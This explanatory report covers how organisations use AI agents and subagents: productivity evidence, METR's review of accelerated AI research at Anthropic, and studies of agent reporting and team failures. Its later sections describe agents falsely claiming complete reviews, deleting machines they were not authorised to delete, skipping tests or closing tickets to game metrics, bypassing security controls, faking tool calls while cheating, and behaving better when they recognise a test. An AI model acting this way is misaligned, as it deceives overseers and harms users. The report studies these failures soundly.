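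The structure was meant to prevent agents that share ideas from settling on one line of reasoning too early, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin". The differences in success rates are large, but with 23 problems, each step up is only five more solutions. Success rates alone also can't show how much of the improvement came from better organisation and how much from more computing. In another test, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement scored up to 13 points higher, but which one was better depended on the task.

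Anthropic also used 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents chose where to look, discussed their work on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while independent agents that were each told to search a particular part of the code found 21.

The two methods differ much less in efficiency than in the total number of flaws they found. The 45 agents used 27 million tokens, about four times as many as the 6.5 million used by the independent agents. They found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3 for the independent agents. But roughly half of their 266 flaws were outside the core folders where the independent agents had to search. Counting only flaws in those folders, the 45 agents found about 5 per million tokens, which understates their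 efficiency there because the 27 million tokens include those spent searching elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. A fair test would let the independent agents search everywhere too, with the same number of tokens.

The swarm and the independent agents each found many flaws that the other missed. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the two methods together found 275 different flaws. The model also mattered a great deal. A similar swarm using Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview found 41 flaws.

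### Why companies began to delegate more selectively

In 2026, Anthropic and GitHub concluded that agents were often delegating work they could do better themselves. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that a single agent with skills (the saved instructions described earlier) frequently produced better work than a design with subagents in comparisons at several large customers, often faster and more cheaply. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents to serve its customers, which slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Companies often gave each department its own subagent, so the system followed the organisation chart instead of the structure of the task.

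Anthropic still recommends subagents when a cluttered context measurably harms performance, when several tasks can run in parallel in separate contexts, or when one agent has conflicting instructions or trouble choosing among its tools. The advice is fairly credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest in selling more tokens.

GitHub changed its coding agent, Copilot CLI, after finding that it sometimes started a subagent for a simple edit and then waited while the subagent repeated searches or looked for files in the wrong place. The new version handles simple work itself. When it delegates, it passes the subagent the information it has already gathered and does other work while the subagent runs. In a randomised test on real users, failed tool calls per session fell by 23%. Waiting time fell by 3% to 5% in slower sessions, and GitHub's quality measures didn't get worse. This is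 rare evidence on subagents in ordinary use, but the test compared two ways of delegating and didn't include a version that never delegates.

### Do stronger models need subagents less?

Subagents add less when the single agent is stronger. On Lyu and colleagues' 16 hard programs, the average gain from subagents shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest model worked longer before stopping, and in the very long runs it divided its code into more files without help. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* found that the benefit of adding agents on tasks involving tools levels off once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

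The trend in the coding study, though, can reverse depending on which programs are included and how their gains are averaged. The median gains on the 16 programs were 4.9, 6.7 and 3.1 points, which is not a steady decline. On the ten hard programs in the random sample, all of which are among the 16, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 and then 8.4 points.

Stronger models also seem to delegate better. Of the six models that Ali and colleagues tested, only the two strongest delegated reliably enough to be useful. In Anthropic's game experiment, newer models merged far more of their work. So with a stronger model, subagents may help less on a job that one agent can finish, but more on one that is too large for one context or has many independent parts. A team that beat a single agent with last year's model may not do so with this year's, so developers have to repeat the comparison at equal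 cost when they change models.

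## How quickly do productivity gains appear?

Developers produce more code within days of adopting an agent. Companies take longer to profit from one, and national productivity figures show little effect of AI so far. Quick gains for individuals therefore poorly predict when a company or a country will benefit. The evidence on timing covers agents in general or AI as a whole, without separating out subagents.

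### The first weeks with a new tool

The long-run estimates from Demirer and colleagues are for developers five to seven months after adoption. The effects on weekly commits were different in earlier months.

| Change in weekly commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Synchronous agents, all | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Claude Code | 186% | 140% | 199% |
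| Codex, synchronous use | 107% | 74% | 94% |
| GitHub's synchronous agent | 107% | 51% | 43% |
| Asynchronous agents, all | 85% | 44% | 34% |
| Codex, asynchronous use | 135% | 51% | 31% |
| GitHub's asynchronous agent | 53% | 37% | 42% |

The increases were larger in the first week, when commits rose by 87% with autocomplete and 259% with synchronous agents, and asynchronous agents added commits equal to 554% of the developer's earlier output. Demirer and colleagues think most of this was experimentation. Results for the study's non-AI products support this explanation, because first-week commits also rose by 137% with GitHub Pro and 413% with Docker.

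Part of the spike also comes from how the researchers dated adoption. They count adoption of an asynchronous agent from the day it opens its first pull request for a developer, so the first week always includes some of the agent's work. For Claude Code, they count from the day the developer commits an instruction file. That commit alone puts a developer who averages 0.4 commits a week 150% above her average. Comparing her with a developer who was also active that day removes some of the distortion, but the asynchronous estimate has no comparison group. If a company judges an agent on a two-week trial, a lot of the gain it measures will therefore come from novelty.

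The later fall for asynchronous agents could come from people giving up on them rather than from regular users getting less out of them, because the estimate includes everyone who ever tried one. If ten developers each get ten commits from an agent in the first month and six then stop using it, the average falls by 60%, even though the other four still get ten each. The same fall could occur if all ten used the agent less, and the averages can't show which happened.

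Lines of code, files and commits settled by about week five, while releases rose gradually, with no jump at adoption. In the first week, releases were about 25% lower relative to the matched developers, perhaps because those developers were all opening a pull request on the day of adoption and so had work closer to finished. Code may not ship until months after it is written, so a study that stops after ten weeks could miss much of the effect on final output.

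### Practice or better models?

The gain from synchronous agents dipped and then recovered, from 90% to 109%. Developers may have learned to use the agents better, or the agents may have improved. The full sample can't separate these explanations, because developers started using the agents at different times. One developer's twenty-fifth week might come before a major model release and another's after it.

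To separate the effect of practice from that of better models, Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch. These developers had all used the tool for nearly the same length of time when a new model came out. Among early users of Claude Code, the tool's effect declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. If practice were the main cause, the rise should have been more gradual and started earlier.

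By comparison, early users of autocomplete adopted it in mid-2022 and used essentially the same model for the whole period. Their commits spiked at first but never rose again, although they had months to practise. The researchers therefore credit better models with most of the later gain from agents. They also cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that Cursor users sent the editor's agent 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appeared, with the increase concentrated in complex tasks.

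I'd expect practice to matter more for agents than this comparison suggests, though, since there isn't much to learn about accepting an autocomplete suggestion.

Someone who uses Claude Code has to learn what to delegate, how to describe it and when to interrupt. The evidence after Opus 4.5 also covers only a few weeks, and GitHub's synchronous agent never recovered from its dip. A better test would compare beginners with experienced users just after a new model comes out. If both groups gain equally, the improvement comes from the model, but if experienced users gain more, practice helps people get more from a better model.

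Whether the later gains come from better models or from practice matters to a company deciding when to adopt agents. A company that adopts a year late gets any gains from better models on its first day, but it is a year behind on any gains that come from practice.

### Why a company's productivity may fall first

A company often has to change how it works before a new technology pays off. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

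Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to rewrite procedures, organise data and train colleagues. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten employees' work is valuable, but the company's accounts don't record it as output. Two years later all 100 are back at their usual work, and the new procedures help them produce 120 units. Measured productivity understates the company's performance in the first year and overstates it later, because the later figures leave out the investment that made the gain possible.

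The early work of adopting agents includes writing project notes and skills, building tests that an agent can run, and deciding which files it may open. A software company may also have to move people into code review to prevent a backlog of extra code.

Company surveys do not yet show more firms profiting from AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is consistent with a J-curve in which the gains come later, but also with AI doing little for most companies. The question covers all kinds of AI, and the answers reflect respondents' beliefs about their own companies.

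The share of companies reporting profit gains can also stay flat while the gains grow, because a company whose gain rises from 1% of profit to 5% is counted once both times. New adopters, still paying for the changeover, can hold the share down while older adopters do better. Some productivity gains never reach profit, because competition forces companies to cut prices or employees use the time they save to go home earlier. The survey is good evidence only against the idea that profit gains spread quickly to many more companies.

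Firm-level studies of agents mostly measure earlier stages of production. Sarkar and He et al., for example, both found large rises in merged pull requests. Neither result looks like the initial dip of a J-curve, but the early costs would appear in staff time, token bills and profit rather than in merged code. To detect them, researchers would need the accounts of similar companies that adopted agents at different times.

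Companies also control some of the delay. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters took up Codex within months of the company organising training, though using it may or may not have made them more productive.

### A company that seems to be speeding up

Anthropic is unusually well placed to see quick gains, because its staff build the agents they use and much of their work is coding and running experiments, which agents handle relatively well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that its agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. The company doesn't say how much of the increase, if any, is due to that delegation.

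Code is an intermediate product, however, and Anthropic's final products are its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the models are improving faster. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

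The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly scores had risen since October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
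| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At the main estimate, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19. Bot Mutiny notes at least two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the acceleration would be partly an illusion, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

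*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

Eight times as much code has therefore come with roughly twice as much progress. The two figures have different baselines, and research also depends on computing power and good ideas, so the comparison doesn't measure precisely how much the gain shrank. But it fits the pattern on GitHub, where gains shrank as work moved toward a finished product. The result is also limited to well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it may not apply to messier work.

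Even at Anthropic, the gain wasn't immediate. Claude Code came out in February 2025, about eight months before the faster period began. Staff may have needed time to adapt, or the models may not have been good enough until then. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a larger part in the acceleration of late 2025.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the matter.

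METR found no bottlenecks that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Readers therefore have to take METR's word about bottlenecks, which matter most for whether the gains will continue. The case for a lasting acceleration also depends on models Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

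The date of the speed-up is disputed too. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes this as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If a company with this much data on its own work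 can't easily date an acceleration, an ordinary employer will probably find it harder.

### The wider economy

Most US businesses do not yet use AI, so the wait for productivity gains has not begun for them. About a quarter use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms. The figures measure how many businesses use AI, not how much work they give it, and they don't distinguish agents from chatbots.

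In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it can't reflect the stronger agents released that autumn.

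Simple arithmetic suggests that the national effect would be small. Suppose the businesses that use AI produce a quarter of the country's output, AI helps with a fifth of their work, and it cuts the time for that work by 20%. The total saving is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1%. Spread over three years, that adds about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which normally varies by more than that from year to year. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how AI could help its users a lot while its effect is still hard to find in national statistics.

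AI's effect on GDP is easier to see, but most of it so far comes from spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of this went on imports. Imported equipment adds nothing to GDP, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP, and the estimate barely changes once the model allows for the responses of consumers, businesses and interest rates.

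The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Share prices rise partly because investors expect AI to make companies more profitable, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Part of today's extra GDP may therefore come from people expecting productivity gains they haven't yet seen.

Neither figure includes any productivity gain from using AI. In Furman's simulation, the buildout would raise GDP just as much if the finished data centres stood idle. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also cautions that his results come from a single model. Higher import shares, which are possible judging by the trade data, would make the buildout's effect even smaller.

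### A lag or a small effect?

Large productivity gains can take years to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. But people remember this example because computers eventually raised productivity. Technologies that disappointed also began with years of small gains, so a slow start doesn't show that large gains are coming.

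The J-curve is especially hard to refute if nobody says how long the dip should last, because every bad year can be counted as part of the investment. Comparing companies can test it. If the J-curve is right, those that spent the most on reorganising should do worse at first than similar companies that spent less, and better later. If the effect on productivity is simply small, they will have paid for the changes without pulling ahead.

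Even that test is harder to interpret because models keep improving. If profits rise in 2028, the cause could be a delayed return on the reorganisations of 2026, or agents that didn't exist in 2026. Comparing early adopters with companies that waited would help to distinguish the two. If the companies that waited catch up within a few months of starting, the newer agents probably caused most of the rise.

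## Why do organisations misjudge what their agents have done?

People mostly learn what an agent did from the agent's own report, and these reports often leave out work the agent didn't finish. Subagents add another summary between the work and the person responsible for it. Many organisations also lack a full list of the agents they run. Only one controlled experiment on reporting studied subagents, and the rest of the evidence on reporting and the surveys of organisations cover agents in general.

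### How a warning gets lost on the way to a manager

Take the subagent in the payments update that can't open one folder, and suppose the folder holds the online shop's refund scripts. Every agent's log is complete, and nobody deletes anything. The news might still reach the shop's director like this:

| Who reports to whom | What the report contains | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subagent to lead agent | It found 14 old calls in the files it could read | Which folder it couldn't open |
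| Lead agent to developer | It updated all 14 old calls, and the tests pass | The search was incomplete, and it skipped a refund test that kept timing out |
| Developer to manager | The site now works with the new library | She skimmed the changes, and only agents searched for old calls |
| Manager to director | The payments upgrade is finished, two days early | An agent did the work |

Each report is roughly true, given what its sender had seen. At the end of the month, the refund scripts call a function that no longer exists, and customers don't get their money. The subagent's log contains the error message about the folder, but nobody had a reason to open it until the refunds failed. The manager may not know that subagents keep separate logs.

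Caveats get lost more easily than results because nobody asked for them. If each of the three reports between the subagent and the manager had a 70% chance of including a given caveat, it would reach the manager only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is illustrative, but the chance shrinks with every extra report.

The people in the chain can add their own mistakes. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

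### How often agents claim work they didn't do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with their transcripts. An agent overclaims if it reports work that the transcript shows it didn't do, such as reading a file it never opened. Researchers can apply this definition without guessing whether the agent meant to mislead anyone.

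Twelve models worked through five scenarios, with instructions to explain how they had scoped each review:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519 documents)

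For the eight proprietary models, each scenario's files fitted into the context window together, so these models had room for everything.

The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's context. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed that the review was complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap and 19.6% disclosed it. The researchers call the first two kinds misleading, and these made up most of every model's reports on incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

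These gaps mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a disconnected fraud alarm. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone had to look again.

These rates are probably too high for everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to demand thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, and an agent that fixes one bug in one file has less to overclaim. But the problem also occurs in ordinary use. Their paper cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports.

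Training may be part of the cause. If graders see only an agent's final report, a convincing false claim to have finished scores as high as finishing, and an honest admission of failure may score lower. OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by o3, an earlier model, and began rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

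### What changes when agents use subagents

Smyth and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on delegation. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models each ran five scenarios, 20 times per scenario with an instruction to use subagents and 20 times with an instruction not to, for 1,200 runs in total. The instructions were otherwise identical. The last four rows below divide each set of 600 runs by outcome, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

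| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files covered, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that covered every file | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete runs that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete runs that falsely claimed to be complete | 207 | 98 |

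Delegation improved the reviews. All six models read more and found more defects, and misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. A reader who assumed that every report without a stated gap was complete would have been right 48% of the time without subagents and 69% with them.

But when a delegated review was incomplete, its reader rarely found out. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already above 90% without subagents. Claude Fable 5 went from 65% to 100%, although it had only 22 incomplete reviews with subagents.

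One possible reason is that a lead agent sees its subagents' messages but not their searches. The researchers counted everything the subagents had read, so a lead agent could repeat a subagent's false claim with nothing in its own context to contradict it. They quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Another possibility is that delegation prevented the large gaps but left small ones, which are easier to overlook. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

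It also didn't match the two versions' token budgets, so a single agent told to list every file and tick each one off might achieve much the same result.

### Obstacles left out and results overstated

Newer models don't necessarily report their work more accurately. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, but a company that builds its own agent on the same models would have to write and test its own instructions.

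Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the unchanged scores because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. A model that behaves better in tests than at work could get the same score while becoming less reliable. This is a reason for caution about the scores, but it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra's reports at work got worse.

Agents can also overstate the results of research, though expert readers may catch it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. According to R&D World, their complaints included weak experiments and conclusions the evidence didn't support. The original authors had just spent months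 on the same questions, which is rarely true of a manager reading an agent's report.

### A finished task can still be a failure

Reports can also mislead when the agent did finish the job, because the user may care how it was done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone. A one-line report that it had cleaned up three machines would have been accurate, but would have omitted that they weren't the three the user had authorised it to delete.

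Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call cases like this delegation failures, meaning that the agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find the failures. They left out complaints that an agent simply wasn't capable of the job. The remaining 6,623 failures, from 4,367 posts, fell into 23 categories in seven groups:

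| Group | Share of failures | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without progress; uses too many resources; stops too early |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction; departs from the agreed plan; plans unwanted work; doesn't adapt when circumstances change |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its actions, its environment, its tools or its sources |
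| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Works outside the task; takes a serious step without asking; gets round a security control; asks too often; steps outside its role; starts unneeded subagents or gives them too much access |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds too certain; gives in to the user against the evidence; flatters; overrates its own work |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals private data |
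| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes the check but misses the point |

The smallest group may be the most likely to mislead a manager. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Another measured a support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and it began closing them before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. In both cases the manager's dashboard would have shown an improvement.

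The percentages are shares of complaints and don't show how often each failure happens. People post about failures that they notice and that annoy them. Failures involving subagents were 42 of the 6,623, but most of the posts predate the spread of automatic delegation, and a user may never see which subagents an agent started.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read about five of the failures and rated them. The failures they considered most severe were generally the ones they thought would be hardest to notice, such as an agent bypassing a security control. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios and don't measure how often people miss failures. Participants may also have judged some failures to be severe because they were hard to notice. Still, the result is a bad sign for companies that rely on staff to notice and report failures.

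The survey also shows that people recall few failures unprompted. When asked to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. A manager who asks staff what went wrong with their agents this quarter will therefore get an incomplete list, even if everyone answers honestly.

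### Do organisations know which agents they run?

Most surveys on this question come from companies that sell security products, and alarming results help their sales. The most quoted figure is that 82% of organisations have found AI agents they didn't know about. It comes from a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. According to The Paypers, the vendor Token Security commissioned the survey. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) advises treating the results as rough.

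The 82% includes companies that found one forgotten script as well as companies that found hundreds of unapproved agents. It also partly measures who has searched, because companies that never look don't find any. A more useful result, reported by IT Brief UK, is that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, an agent that someone set up for a project last spring may still be running, with the same passwords and access.

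Other surveys cover ownership, permissions and logs:

- **Ownership:** In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, described in *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, 43% of respondents had come across gaps in ownership and accountability. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports from a survey of 228 professionals that responsibility for agents' access was fragmented.
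- **Permissions:** Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* surveyed more than 300 security executives. Fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they had authority to do. Okta sells software for managing that access.
- **Logs:** In the survey that asked about ownership gaps, 45% could trace an agent's session from start to finish. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey by the consultancy EY and the consortium behind AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in which 38% monitored prompts, tool calls and outputs from end to end. Only 17% monitored interactions between agents, which is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking about subagents.

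There is less evidence from sources with nothing to sell. *Governing at Machine Speed* also cites a review by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found that only five had comprehensive data. The review covers AI in general and predates the common use of agents, but listing an agency's AI projects should be easier than listing agents that any employee can create in minutes.

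In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an academic study of people who work in software, about 27% of users considered their agents transparent, 63% called them partly or conditionally transparent, and 58% wanted persistent information or audit logs. One interviewee understood the agent's individual permission requests but was no longer sure what it was doing once it could skip them.

Independent and commercial sources both report that many organisations have incomplete records of their agents, but none is good enough to establish how many organisations do. A company would learn more by searching its own systems for an afternoon than from any of these percentages.

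### Missing, unread and confusing records

The shop's records were complete, but nobody read them. Other organisations have no records, or have records that nobody can understand. The solution depends on which problem a company has, since hiring people to read logs won't help if there are no logs.

Some records are missing because the organisation's tools don't cover every agent. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an ordinary software inventory lists installed products, so it misses agents that have no installer and can't show whether anybody uses the tools it does list. Organisations also choose not to keep some records. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that some AI providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs. A hospital may have good privacy reasons to do so, but it then can't reconstruct what an agent did last month.

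People leave records unread because they are long and the summary is short. If a lead agent starts ten subagents and each leaves twenty pages of transcript, the developer can read 200 pages or a one-paragraph summary. Reading everything would use up much of the time she saved by delegating. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues settled on a compromise of always reading the list of changes instead of trusting the agent's summary of them.

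Even someone who opens the log may not understand it. Mittal and colleagues note that raw logs list actions in order but don't connect them to what the user asked for. Subagents make this harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording every handoff and giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. Without separate identifiers, if one of five identical subagents couldn't open the refund folder, the log might list the failure only under "the coding agent", and nobody could tell which subagent's findings to distrust.

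Some logs take expertise to interpret. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a planted error. In some runs, the model rewrote the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also stated in those runs that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The log would correctly show that the agent had read the whole file, but only a reader who could follow the proof would know that the agent hadn't checked it.

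### Don't agents leave better records than people?

Organisations can misjudge what their employees have done, too. If an employee says she has checked 240 proofs, her manager usually can't find out how many she opened. Smyth and colleagues could check what every agent had done because the software had recorded each action. Nobody ran the same test on people, who also skim documents and say they have read them. The study therefore shows that agents' reports are unreliable, but not that they are less reliable than employees' reports.

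A complete log also makes some checks easy. Smyth and colleagues used an ordinary program, without any AI judgement, to measure which files an agent had read. A company could do the same and attach a list of unread files to every report. In the shop's case, the list would have shown the developer the refund folder before she approved the pull request, whatever the subagent and the lead agent had left out.

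This works only if the log is genuine and records the actions the agent makes claims about. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while trying to cheat on a test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. That was an extreme case, but it is a good reason to keep logs where the agent can't edit them.

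People's progress reports are also easier to interpret than agents', because managers learn their colleagues' habits, which don't appear in any log. A manager who has worked with someone for years knows when that person's "nearly finished" means Friday and when it means next month. An agent's habits can change with the next model, as the GPT-6.2 results show, and the manager then has to learn them again.

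## What goes wrong in groups of agents that checking each one alone would miss?

A group of agents could produce something that none of them would have produced alone, even if each did its own part properly and reported it honestly. Nearly all the evidence comes from controlled tests of multi-agent systems, some with a lead agent that divided the work and others made up of peers.

### When nobody checks the whole

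Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of $1,445. A program that stays within budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents had both goals and had to decide how much to compromise on each.

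Each model wrote a program both alone and as a team, in which a project manager divided the work and eight agents wrote the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a detection rate for sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the program the model wrote alone. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

The team's choice isn't a mistake by every standard, because a program that misses more cases also costs less. But a hospital that tested one agent and then deployed a team would get a very different program from the one it had approved.

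Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real patient records less often, so they were less likely to see it miss patients. When they did see this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some called it another agent's job, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some ignored it. Users usually want agents to keep to their assigned parts, since an agent that rewrites everyone else's files causes trouble too. But if no agent is assigned to check the whole program, it may go unchecked.

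The way a lead agent divides the work can also remove a constraint. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study on similar tasks, found that agents tended to drop any constraint that the manager hadn't written into their instructions. In simulated consulting firms, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't raise ethical concerns. Agents with broader roles raised them by email, but the other agents ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the senders.

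### Why a safety lead helped more than a group chat

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team on the sepsis program and on a program that recommends news articles. In the news task, increasing total views conflicts with limiting the share of misinformation, because the most viewed articles were mostly false. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the basic team's safety score across five Claude models. The last column shows how much of the sepsis gain was associated with more testing, noticing and fixing.

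| Change | Sepsis | News | Share of sepsis gain explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents. It was responsible for the safety of the finished program and was allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work and then gave to everyone.

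On the sepsis task, the group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview agents but none of it for Opus 4.6 agents. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap either, so it seems to matter that one agent has the job of ensuring safety.

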